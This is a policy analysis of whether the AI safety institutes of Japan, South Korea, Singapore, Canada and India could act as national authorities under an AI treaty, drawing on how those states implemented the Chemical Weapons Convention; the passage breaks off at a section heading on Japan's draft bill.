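# Could the AI institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and India serve as national authorities under an AI treaty?

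## What a treaty's national authority does and what a candidate needs

A national authority is the body a state names to carry out a treaty at home and to deal with the treaty's international organisation. Treaties on weapons and dangerous materials rely on such bodies because an international organisation has no police, courts or company register of its own in member states, so it has to work through an office that can use the state's. A treaty that limited or monitored advanced AI would need national authorities for the same reason. Most of what it would govern happens inside private data centres, and each member state would need someone to find those data centres, collect reports about them, check the reports and admit foreign inspectors.

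Some governments already fund a body that appears to be a candidate. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, states began to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and test AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India each have one. Each sits inside a host body (a ministry, agency, research institute or university).

| Institute | Host body | Founded |
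|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | February 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 |
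| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission | January 2025 |

No AI treaty with inspections exists as of December 2026, so the duties these institutes would have under one are partly guesswork. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it leaves supervision to its members and provides for no international inspectors. Six companies signed a voluntary one-page safety agreement at the White House in late September 2026, but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

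Work between Washington and Beijing is still at the stage of research and talks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes checking methods of varying maturity that need more research and testing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two governments are likely to spend at least one to two years reaching a layered set of arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. The duties of an AI authority therefore have to come from an older treaty that already provides for inspections of private industry and from the designs that researchers have published for AI.

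### The job under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It is a good model for AI because it also regulates ordinary businesses. Some chemicals used in weapons are also used in pesticides, inks and plastics, so the Convention lets companies make them but subjects those companies to checks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the inspectors. All five states in the table are parties to the Convention, and each had to set up a national authority for it.

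Article VII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each member state to make the treaty's bans binding on everyone on its territory, with criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own citizens abroad. Each state must also name a national authority to serve as "the national focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and other members, and notify the OPCW of its choice when the treaty takes effect for that state.

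The article does not specify the authority's powers, staff or degree of independence. The heavier obligations, such as reporting on industry and opening plants to inspectors, fall on the state as a whole, and each state decides which office carries them out. A government could name an authority by letter, but to meet the other obligations it would need a law that binds companies.

The work starts with finding those companies. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly from those with almost no peaceful use (Schedule 1) to those that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals. Each group has its own reporting threshold. The state must report any site that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year. For some Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is one tonne in any of the previous three years.

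Many such firms have never thought of themselves as part of arms control and will not come forward unless the law requires it. Australia's implementing act (Australian Government, 1994) contains the usual tools: permits for certain facilities, compulsory notifications, record-keeping duties, a power for the authority's director to seek information for declarations, and compliance inspections by Australia's own inspectors.

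A declaration is a required report on relevant facilities or activities. The authority gathers the companies' figures, checks them, combines them into a national declaration and sends it to The Hague. The first declaration is due within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for the state. After that, the state reports each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, it also reports the next year's plans at least 60 days before that year begins.

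Companies may have to retrieve three years of records, and the authority has to query any that look odd. Nobody can do this within the 30-day limit without preparation, so the domestic duty to report has to bind companies before the treaty binds the state.

Inspectors then check the declarations, mostly through routine inspections, which are planned visits that involve no accusation of a breach. The UK government (2016) tells British companies that these inspections aim to verify that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities match it. Under the Convention's annex on verification, the amount of notice a state receives depends on the chemicals involved.

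| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest visit, unless both sides agree to extend |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, first inspection | 72 hours before the team reaches its point of entry to the country | Depends on the risk at the site |
| Schedule 1, later inspections | 24 hours before the team reaches its point of entry | Depends on the risk at the site |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
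| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

A member state can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects a breach. The inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country.

Under the OPCW text, a state notified of an inspection at a Schedule 2 plant has one hour to acknowledge the notice. Someone then has to tell the company, find escorts and interpreters, arrange transport and, if the team is flying in on a chartered aircraft, approve the flight plan at least three hours before take-off. The state has to help the team reach the plant within 12 hours of landing. Company staff give a briefing of no more than three hours. The inspectors can then examine the plant, read records,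 interview employees and ask for photographs and samples, while the state's escorts watch everything but must not slow them down. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the state and the site's managers, and a state representative countersigns the document. The final report follows within ten days of the inspection.

The volume of this work is fairly predictable. No Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site receives more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants together, the annual limit per country is three visits plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight visits a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive at most 20. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counted 22 inspections of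 all types in 2023.

Companies tolerate the visits partly because the Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. The state may point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, so long as it still demonstrates compliance. Inspectors may not record unrelated things they happen to see, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Plans and photographs of a plant can stay locked up at the plant, and the national authority may store some of the confidential data itself. For many sites the state, through its national authority, also negotiates a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out in advance the areas inspectors may enter and the records they may read.

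When inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the state's representative about it. The representative must resolve it during the visit if possible, and the inspectors record any open questions in their report. If uncertainties remain in the report, or if the national authority cooperated badly, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state to explain. If doubts still remain, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a committee of member states, which can ask the state to fix the problem by a set date and in grave cases can go to the United Nations Security Council. One company's poor bookkeeping can therefore become a diplomatic problem for its government. The OPCW has no power to fine the company or search its offices, so any punishment for refusal or false figures has to come from domestic law.

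### The same duties in an AI treaty

Researchers have published several designs detailed enough to show what an AI treaty would regulate in place of chemical plants. The most concrete is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

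If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not complete a banned run in any practical time.

The draft presents its figures as best guesses, and they are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would have banned it. A threshold this low would also cover universities, hospitals and medium-sized firms with a few racks of chips. A milder treaty might cover a handful of data centres in each of the five countries. The choice of threshold would affect the required size of a national authority more than any other single decision.

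The published designs mostly agree on the main tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Six include challenge inspections, five require reports on the use of computing power, and four would have an authority approve training runs in advance. The paper covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty problems, which a national authority exists to solve.

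To find the companies, a national authority would have to find their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations that states make on joining. Outside observers could not find all the chips alone. The research group Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, has identified facilities that hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, roughly 600 times the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. To find smaller sites, an authority would depend on sales records, import data, electricity connections, whistleblowers and the duty to report. Scher and colleagues assign the search to intelligence services and domestic law-enforcement agencies, which are unlike research institutes.

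A chemical company usually knows what its own plant makes, but the owner of a data centre may not know what its chips are being used for. It may rent the building to a cloud company, which rents the chips to a developer in another country, and only the developer knows what it is training. An AI declaration would need facts from all three. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require sellers of computing power to check their customers' identities.

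Checking the declarations would take arithmetic and engineering. Suppose a company declares a site with 10,000 chips and one training run of 10^24 operations in June. At the rate used earlier, those chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The declared run accounts for a little over two days of work, so the authority has to ask what the chips did for the rest of the month. The answer may well be innocent, since most chips spend much of their time serving existing models to customers, but the authority needs staff who know enough to ask and to test the reply. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

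*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six sources of evidence for such tests. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. A national authority would need engineers for the technical sources and legal backing for the human ones, because an employee who reports an employer needs protection from dismissal and prosecution.

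Inspection visits would change the most under an AI treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of data centres as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The lack of continuous monitoring is a serious gap because a company can stop a training run in minutes and delete the logs, whereas a chemical process is more likely to leave residues that sampling can detect. A 48-hour notice period would give the company time to do both before inspectors arrived.

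For this reason, Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose jointly monitored gates, so that nobody can carry chips in or out unseen, and cameras inside the building pointed at the chips. They judge the gates highly feasible in under two years. An AI authority might have to host a resident team of inspectors, whereas a chemical authority sends escorts for a few days at a time.

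Trade secrets would be harder to protect as well. The most valuable thing in an AI data centre is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the product. Some newer methods try to let inspectors check a company's claims without seeing its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a verifier monitors the cable between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier records all traffic as timestamped hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If the verifier later asks, the company has to show that its declared work matches the stored codes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* likewise recommends that every scheme check only a narrow set of agreed claims and withhold weights, training data and customer data. The authority would then handle fewer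 secrets, but it would need staff who can judge whether the equipment records everything.

A treaty might also require tests of the models themselves, for which the only close chemical counterpart is sampling. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for models to be rigorously evaluated before release for their ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. Testing models is the duty here that is closest to what an AI safety institute already does.

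Much of this equipment is still at the research stage. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A new authority would probably start with paper declarations, a chip registry and visits, which already work and require legal powers more than new technology.

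### Eight tests for a candidate

These duties give eight tests, which a state can meet through several bodies. A ministry might hold the compulsory powers, meaning legal powers to demand information, enter premises or give orders, backed by penalties. An institute might act as its technical agent, doing the expert work without holding those powers. This makes weak staffing easier to repair than a missing power, because a ministry can borrow engineers from an institute but can't borrow a right of entry that no body in the country has.

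The authority first needs a statute that sets out its tasks, because its powers depend on it. A government that created an institute by cabinet decision, or through a line in a ministry's budget, can end it the same way. If a company asked which law required it to answer the institute's questions, the institute would have none to cite.

The authority must be able to compel unwilling companies to provide information about both past and current activity. Without that power, it can only ask, and some companies will leave out information they don't want to disclose. The state will then submit a return on day 30 that it knows is incomplete, which puts the state itself in breach.

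A power of entry must cover both the authority's own officials and international inspectors, who are foreign citizens with no standing in domestic law. Both must be able to enter within the notice period. If officials first have to persuade a court that a crime has taken place, they cannot use the power for routine inspections, which involve no suspicion. Inspectors then have to wait while lawyers argue with the data centre's landlord about access.

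Penalties have to be large enough to change a developer's decision about whether to comply. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. If the maximum fine for a false declaration is a few tens of thousands of dollars, paying it is cheaper than disclosure. A penalty that the government has promised not to use deters about as little.

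Legal power over foreign companies matters more for these five states than for the United States or China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The law should bind whoever owns or runs a data centre in the country, whatever their nationality, and require foreign developers that rent chips there to name a local representative with access to the records. Otherwise, a local sales office can tell the authority that its parent company holds the information, and the parent company can ignore the authority's request.

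To keep secrets, the candidate needs secure premises and computers, an exemption from freedom of information laws, and a legal duty of confidentiality with penalties for staff who breach it. It should also be able to vet the people it hires. An institute that depends on visiting academics and shared university networks would struggle to meet these requirements. Companies would notice the weakness even before a leak, and would hand over summaries instead of records, citing security with some justification.

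A national authority's technical staff must be able to find an error in a declaration without outside help. They need to understand chips, data-centre power and networks, and training software, and enough of them must be on permanent contracts to answer a notice at any hour. Skill in testing how a finished model behaves is useful but is only part of the expertise required. An authority without such staff would forward companies' figures to the international organisation without catching the mistakes, and would learn of them from the inspectors.

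The last test is independence, which here means only that neither the companies nor the ministry that promotes AI can decide what the authority reports. This depends mostly on who appoints and can dismiss the head, who sets the budget, whether anyone outside the authority can delay or rewrite a finding, and whether the authority's access to companies depends on their goodwill. An institute that tests models only when developers invite it is not independent of them, even if it takes none of their money, because they may stop inviting it after a harsh report.

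A treaty may not need its national authorities to be independent. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require it. A national authority represents its state, and international inspectors exist because other states will not take its word. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety goes further, obliging members to keep the functions of the nuclear regulator effectively separate from those of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

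The nuclear rule seems the better guide for AI. International inspectors start from the sites a state has declared, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared ones is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a breach falls. Much would then depend on how thoroughly the national authority searches for undeclared sites, and a ministry that measures its success in new data centres has reasons not to search thoroughly. An official could ask the authority to leave an unexplained gap in one company's figures until after an investment announcement, and by the next annual declaration the gap would have become the baseline without anyone having falsified anything.

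## How the same five states set up their chemical weapons authorities

All five states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and none of them made a research institute its national authority. Japan divides the role among its foreign, economy and defence ministries. Singapore gives it to its customs service, Canada to its foreign ministry, and India to an office under the Cabinet Secretariat. South Korea's trade and industry ministry administers that country's chemical weapons law. Japan has the clearest example of a technical institute with its own role in the law, and that institute acts on a minister's instructions.

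### The dates, and the years without a law

The Convention gave its first members years to prepare. Under its terms, it could not take effect until at least two years after it opened for signature, and it took effect on 29 April 1997, more than four years after the five states had signed. Singapore ratified in May 1997 and became a member the following month.

| State | Ratified | Treaty took effect for the state | Implementing law passed | Main powers in force | Time under the treaty without those powers | From signature to main powers |
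|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | September 1995 | April 1997 | April 1995 | May 1995 to April 1997, in stages | None | 4 years 3 months |
| South Korea | April 1997 | April 1997 | August 1996 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Singapore | May 1997 | June 1997 | 2000 | June 2000 | About 3 years | 7 years 4 months |
| Canada | September 1995 | April 1997 | July 1995 | January 2001 | 3 years 8 months | 7 years 11 months |
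| India | September 1996 | April 1997 | August 2000 | July 2005 | 8 years 2 months | 12 years 5 months |

Japan's chemical weapons law was fully in force on the day the treaty took effect. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the history on *Chemical Weapons*, a site it runs to help other countries' authorities. Japan enacted the law on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway. Officials could hardly have drafted 48 articles in that time, so the attack probably sped an existing bill through parliament. It certainly brought forward the first controls, on sarin and similar chemicals, which began a month later, before the treaty took effect.

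The Government of Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) sets out the stages in which the rest of the law took effect. Companies' duties to report past production, trade and output of organic chemicals began on 19 March 1997, 41 days before the Convention took effect. The provisions on foreign inspectors began on the same day as the Convention. The Convention allows 30 days for a first declaration, so METI had 71 days in which it could legally compel companies to provide those figures.

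Canada passed its law almost as early but took years to bring it into force. The Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) received assent on 13 July 1995 but left its starting date to a cabinet order. According to the government's commencement note, most of the Act took effect on 1 January 2001. The section that forbids making or holding Schedule 1 chemicals without authorisation took effect on 1 July 2004, more than seven years after the treaty did.

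The Act requires companies to supply "prescribed" information at a "prescribed" time, so the government could not collect any information under it until officials had written regulations specifying what companies must supply and when. That may explain part of the delay, though the Act contains no stated reason for it.

Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) dates from 26 August 2000 but took effect nearly five years later, on 1 July 2005, without the sections on compulsory registration. Because parliament in both countries passed the law years before the powers existed, anyone judging a state's readiness for an AI treaty should look for the commencement order and the regulations as well as the act.

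Singapore's gap arose because it legislated late. The Government of Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2000) is dated 1 June 2000, three years after the ratification date given in Singapore Customs' *Chemical Weapons Convention Overview*. Other laws, such as those on imports, may have met some of the convention's requirements in the meantime.

South Korea's parliament passed its act eight months before the treaty took effect, and the government ratified the treaty one day before it took effect. This looks like the order Japan followed, but whether it was the same depends on when the act's powers began.

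### Inspections before the law

An authority can operate without a statute, as India's did for eight years. A government resolution created the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) on 5 May 1997, six days after the treaty took effect, according to its *About Us* page. NACWC became a statutory authority only in June 2005, but its yearly figures show 23 international inspections from 1997 to 2004, six at Schedule 1 sites and 17 at ordinary chemical plants.

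Inspectors first visited ordinary industrial plants in India in 1998, and two of those visits were to Schedule 2 sites. The visits came within 20 months of the treaty taking effect and about seven years before India's own law took effect. India's record is the best guide to how soon inspectors arrive, because the dates of the first inspections in the other four states remain unconfirmed.

These inspections depended on companies' cooperation. The Act made it an offence to refuse or obstruct an inspector, so before July 2005 the authority could not threaten a reluctant company with a penalty for doing so. NACWC's figures show no refusals, but they list only completed inspections, so they would leave out both refusals and plants that were never declared.

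After the law took effect, OPCW inspections in India rose from an average of about three a year in 1997–2004 to about 20 a year in 2006–2019. The law does not explain all of that rise, because the OPCW chooses which sites to inspect. More than half of its inspections in India to date have been at plants making other organic chemicals, which it had visited only four times before 2005.

The law did not fix the shortage of staff either. In 2010 India's chemicals ministry told a parliamentary committee that the authority had a "very small set up in New Delhi" and very few officers who could enforce the Act. India had just declared 582 plant sites across the country. *The Chemical Weapons Convention (Amendment) Bill, 2010* (Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers, 2010) records a proposal to fix this by letting officials from other central government departments serve as enforcement officers.

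The committee agreed but first wanted proof of technical qualifications and training. According to the notifications listed by India Code, the amendment took effect in November 2012, and the rules on who qualified followed in March 2014. The whole process of allowing the use of existing government staff took almost four years.

The same committee heard that registration had stalled because the 2000 Act required everyone who made a relevant chemical to register, with no minimum quantity, although the Convention itself has thresholds. Enforcing this would have required many small firms to register, so the government held the section back and in 2010 asked parliament to add exemptions and thresholds. Registration could stall in the same way under an AI law that required every owner of AI chips to register.

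### Where each state put the powers

Singapore chose its customs agency, which already had officers at the border. Singapore Customs' *Legislation* names the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the lead ministry for the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act and Singapore Customs as the national authority. According to Singapore Customs' *Offences*, companies need a licence from the agency to make, use, store or trade the controlled chemicals, and must file declarations. The Act also provides for national inspectors, separate from the OPCW's, and police officers are among those who may enforce it.

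Singapore added the Director-General of Customs and customs officers to the Act's list of authorised officers on 14 December 2007, seven years after the law began, according to amendment marks in the Government of Singapore's copy of the law. Singapore could therefore change who held the powers by rewriting a definition.

A customs service would be useful under an AI treaty because it sees AI chips when they enter the country. It would be much weaker at judging what those chips compute, and would need a technical agent for that.

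Canada's Act lets a minister name any part of the federal public administration as the national authority. The authority is in the foreign ministry, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian National Authority to the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Companies can send their information to the authority or to another federal body that the minister authorises to collect it, so one body can handle diplomacy while another collects data. A similar clause in an AI law could cover an institute inside a federal department but not one at a university.

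Canada's rules on entry cover what happens when the person in charge of a site refuses an inspection, a problem that an AI authority would also face. Canadian officials and OPCW inspectors may enter a site only with that person's consent or a judge's warrant. To get a warrant, officials must show that the site falls under the Act, that entry is necessary and that someone has refused entry or is likely to refuse it. They do not have to show that anyone has broken the law.

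The judge can decide on a warrant without hearing the company, and officials can enter without one if the situation is too urgent to get it. Once inside, the authority's representative can direct the company to open areas, allow copies and photographs, permit interviews and provide samples. Information that officials collect is privileged under the Act, with a few exceptions. Penalties reach 500,000 Canadian dollars and five years in prison, and each day of a continuing offence counts as a separate offence.

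India put its authority, NACWC, near the top of government. A steering committee under the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, oversees it. NACWC has a chairperson and eight directors, seven of whom hold posts elsewhere, in fields such as internal security, hazardous substances, pharmaceuticals and revenue intelligence. Much of the routine work happens at a lower level. According to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW carries out inspection of two companies in Gujarat, Maharashtra*, the chemicals department collects companies' declarations and helps with inspections.

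India's authority has the broadest legal powers of the four states whose laws are easiest to compare. Under India's Act, it can demand information on the relevant chemicals and facilities from any person. It can also order a company to close, or order a supplier to cut off the company's electricity or water. The power to cut off electricity would be particularly well suited to data centres.

Under chapter V of the Act (NACWC, *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*), India's enforcement officers can enter a building to check whether a declaration is correct. One of them must accompany every international inspection.

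The Indian law also limits what the treaty's inspectors can do. It forbids them to send samples to a laboratory outside India, although the Convention provides for analysis at designated laboratories abroad. It lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. States would be tempted to add similar clauses to the laws implementing an AI treaty, such as a ban on taking logs or measurements out of the country. Other members would have to check each law for such limits before relying on it.

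### Japan's split between ministry and technical agent

Japan offers the closest precedent for using an AI institute. The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) is an incorporated administrative agency under METI. Agencies of this type are public bodies that have their own legal personality but work under a ministry. The IPA, which hosts J-AISI, is also an incorporated administrative agency under METI.

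The Japanese Act gives the decisions to the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry. The minister grants and revokes licences, receives companies' notifications, and can demand reports and send officials into the premises of firms that hold licences or handle the most dangerous chemicals. NITE may carry out two of these tasks in place of ministry staff.

NITE accompanies OPCW inspectors on their visits. It also inspects those firms' premises for Japan itself, which includes questioning people, reading records and taking samples. The minister must instruct NITE before either kind of visit and tell it where to go. After a domestic inspection, NITE must report the results to the minister.

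The minister can also give NITE orders about how it does this work, and a NITE officer who disobeys faces a civil fine of up to 200,000 yen. A company that objects to NITE's sampling appeals to the minister. NITE's visits count as inspections under the minister's own power, so a company that turned away NITE staff should face the same penalty as one that turned away ministry officials.

The Act gives NITE no power to choose a site, demand a declaration, grant a licence or punish anyone on its own initiative. Without a minister's order, it has only its expertise and whatever companies agree to show it. J-AISI could fill a similar role if a law named it or the IPA and gave a minister powers to delegate, though delegation would be of little use unless those powers included a power of entry.

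NITE does more than the wording of the Act suggests. NITE's *Chemical Management* describes it as the main member of Japan's side during international inspections. According to METI's status report on the law, *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向* (2026), staff from METI and NITE check a plant's presentation and records on site before the inspectors arrive, then stay with the inspection team throughout.

The same report counts about 380 inspections in the 28 years since the treaty took effect, including 17 in 2025. One of the 2025 inspections involved chemical analysis, for the first time in six years, and NITE ran its own analysis alongside the inspectors'. An AI authority would also need to be able to repeat inspectors' measurements in order to contest a mistaken finding.

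The workload is modest but steady. An earlier status report, METI's *化学兵器禁止法の施行状況と動向について* (2021), puts the usual number of inspections at about 20 a year, each taking about two weeks including preparation. A single team doing them one at a time would be busy for about 40 weeks. METI also receives 80 to 90 forecasts of planned production or use each year and slightly under 600 reports of past activity, more than 80 per cent of them electronically.

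The legislation that established NITE in its present form dates from December 1999 and took effect in 2001, four years after the inspections regime began. Japan started with ministry powers and added NITE as the technical agent later. With AI, the five states have done the reverse, building expertise in their institutes before anyone had the powers to use it.

The size of the fines is one feature of the Japanese model that would transfer badly to AI. Refusing an OPCW inspector or filing a false report on the less dangerous chemicals carries a maximum fine of 300,000 yen, roughly $2,000. That may be enough to deter a chemical company that expects to deal with METI for decades, but a frontier AI developer would hardly notice it.

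The other is the ministry's double role, since METI also looks after the chemical industry's interests. METI's 2021 report and another with figures for 2024 both record that it has pressed the OPCW for changes to lighten the burden of inspections on Japanese companies. This is not improper, and one result, visits to three sites in a row, may simply save everyone time. But if a state's AI ministry also sought lighter inspections, the arrangement would fit poorly with the nuclear rule that separates regulators from promoters. India's authority is no more independent, since the Act places it under the central government's control.

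### How far the record applies to AI

Governments were already familiar with chemical plants when the Convention arrived. NITE, for instance, also helps to screen new chemicals and assess their risks under other laws, as one of its officials explains in a seminar talk, 前田 (2020), in *化学物質管理に関する情報の入手と活用*. Its inspectors therefore work for the same organisation as specialists who know the industry. By contrast, most AI developers have never had a licence or a safety inspection, and officials who visit data centres usually check wiring or fire exits.

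However, chemical regulation was less complete than this contrast implies. Singapore's environment and civil defence agencies began to require their own safety permits for certain chemicals on the Convention's lists only in August 2023, according to 3E's *Singapore to Enhance Regulatory Control of Chemical Weapons Effective 21 August 2023*. India had no working register for years. States hosted inspections while their knowledge of the industry was still patchy, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

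Naming an authority would take as little time for AI as it did for chemical weapons. India named its chemical weapons authority within a week of the treaty taking effect, and a government that already has an AI institute could designate it in a day. A quick designation is little evidence that an authority is ready to do its job, as India's experience over the next eight years showed.

Legislators could draft an AI law faster than they drafted the chemical weapons laws, because they could copy Canada's warrant, India's power over electricity and Japan's rules for a technical agent, none of which depends on chemistry. A serious accident might also speed up the law's passage, as the sarin attack did in Japan. But definitions would take longer to draft. For chemicals, a drafter could copy the Convention's lists and quantities into the law, whereas thresholds for training compute would need regular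 revision as methods improve, and companies would dispute how to count the operations.

The wait between passing a law and using it would probably grow unless governments wrote the regulations alongside the law. Officials would have to specify how a company measures its computing, which company reports it when several share a building, and what records each must keep. Canada took more than five years to bring its chemical weapons law into force, although the treaty did not require the powers for the first 21 months.

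Hiring for an AI authority would also take longer. The Indian committee expected to find enforcement officers in other departments and train them, but few departments have spare engineers who understand large computing clusters. The companies under inspection would also compete to hire those engineers.

The time to a first inspection depends partly on how prepared the international inspectorate is. The OPCW inherited the work of a preparatory commission that had planned procedures and trained inspectors since 1993. An AI treaty that took effect quickly would start without that preparation, and the equipment for checking computing is less mature than that for testing chemicals. An early visit to count chips and read records could still happen within India's 20 months if the site's owner cooperated.

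Negotiators may want to shorten the time between signature and entry into force, because AI changes faster than chemical manufacturing, but the record suggests caution about how far they can go. Japan needed 27 months from signature to pass a law, and the law's remaining provisions took effect only when the treaty did. If an AI treaty took effect one year after signature and the five states moved at the same pace as before, even Japan would spend more than a year as a member without a law. Singapore would spend more than six years, Canada almost seven and India more than eleven.

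Those gaps would do more damage under an AI treaty than they did under the Convention. A chemical plant that escaped inspection in 1998 usually still had its tanks and sales records in 2005. A large data centre can finish a training run within days, and its owner can copy the model abroad within hours. A treaty could guard against this by requiring each state to have its law and regulations in force before it joins, though slower states would then join later.

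## Japan: a growing institute and a bill that would add inspections and penalties

Japan had its chemical weapons law ready on the day the chemical weapons treaty took effect. By contrast, its AI institute, J-AISI, cannot compel anyone, and its AI law has no penalties. A bill outlined on 27 November 2026 would let the government give orders to AI companies and punish those that disobey, but it has not reached parliament. Under the outline, the government would hold the new powers and J-AISI would do the technical work, much as Japan divided its chemical weapons duties between a ministry and NITE.

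### An institute that works by consent

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for an AI safety institute in December 2023, and J-AISI opened inside the IPA two months later. On 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office presented a plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026). According to the plan, J-AISI studies standards for judging whether AI is safe, works out how to carry out evaluations, and cooperates with similar bodies abroad, none of which obliges a company to do anything.

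METI and the Digital Agency are responsible for the institute. Thirteen government bodies take part in its work, including the foreign and defence ministries, the police and the National Security Secretariat, along with five public research organisations. Officials from the ministries involved met twice in March 2026 to discuss the plan.

These connections would help with a treaty's diplomacy and the search for undeclared sites, but they do not establish who is in charge. While preparing the plan, the Cabinet Office received a comment that Japan had no forum for deciding its position on international cooperation. A national authority may have to give inspectors its government's position within hours.

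### What the AI Promotion Act allows

Japan's AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act in English, took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. The text, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), aims above all to keep AI research in Japan and make Japanese industry more competitive.

Under Article 16, the state's main tool, the government collects information on how people develop and use AI, analyses cases in which misuse or poor methods have infringed citizens' rights and interests, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". The Act has no clause on orders, entry or fines, however open-ended that last phrase sounds. If officials asked to inspect a data centre under Article 16, the owner could reasonably ask for a firmer legal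 basis.

Under Article 7, companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government", but there is no penalty if they don't. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, counts Article 7 as, in substance, the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies.

Even the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to, can only ask private companies for help. Its power to request documents covers ministries, local governments and public bodies such as the IPA.

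The Act names neither J-AISI nor the IPA. Under the April plan, J-AISI supports Article 16 surveys by giving technical advice on matters such as deepfakes and discriminatory use of AI in hiring. J-AISI therefore already serves as a technical agent, but companies can ignore the surveys it supports.

A government working group recorded in November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with surveys the state carried out under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. The group identified neither the companies nor the surveys, so the refusals could have come from small firms with little to report or from large developers. A refusal by one large developer would be enough to make Japan's declaration under a treaty incomplete. The episode is the clearest evidence in Japan that a duty to cooperate does not produce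 cooperation when there is no penalty for refusing.

### Four weeks from first meeting to outline

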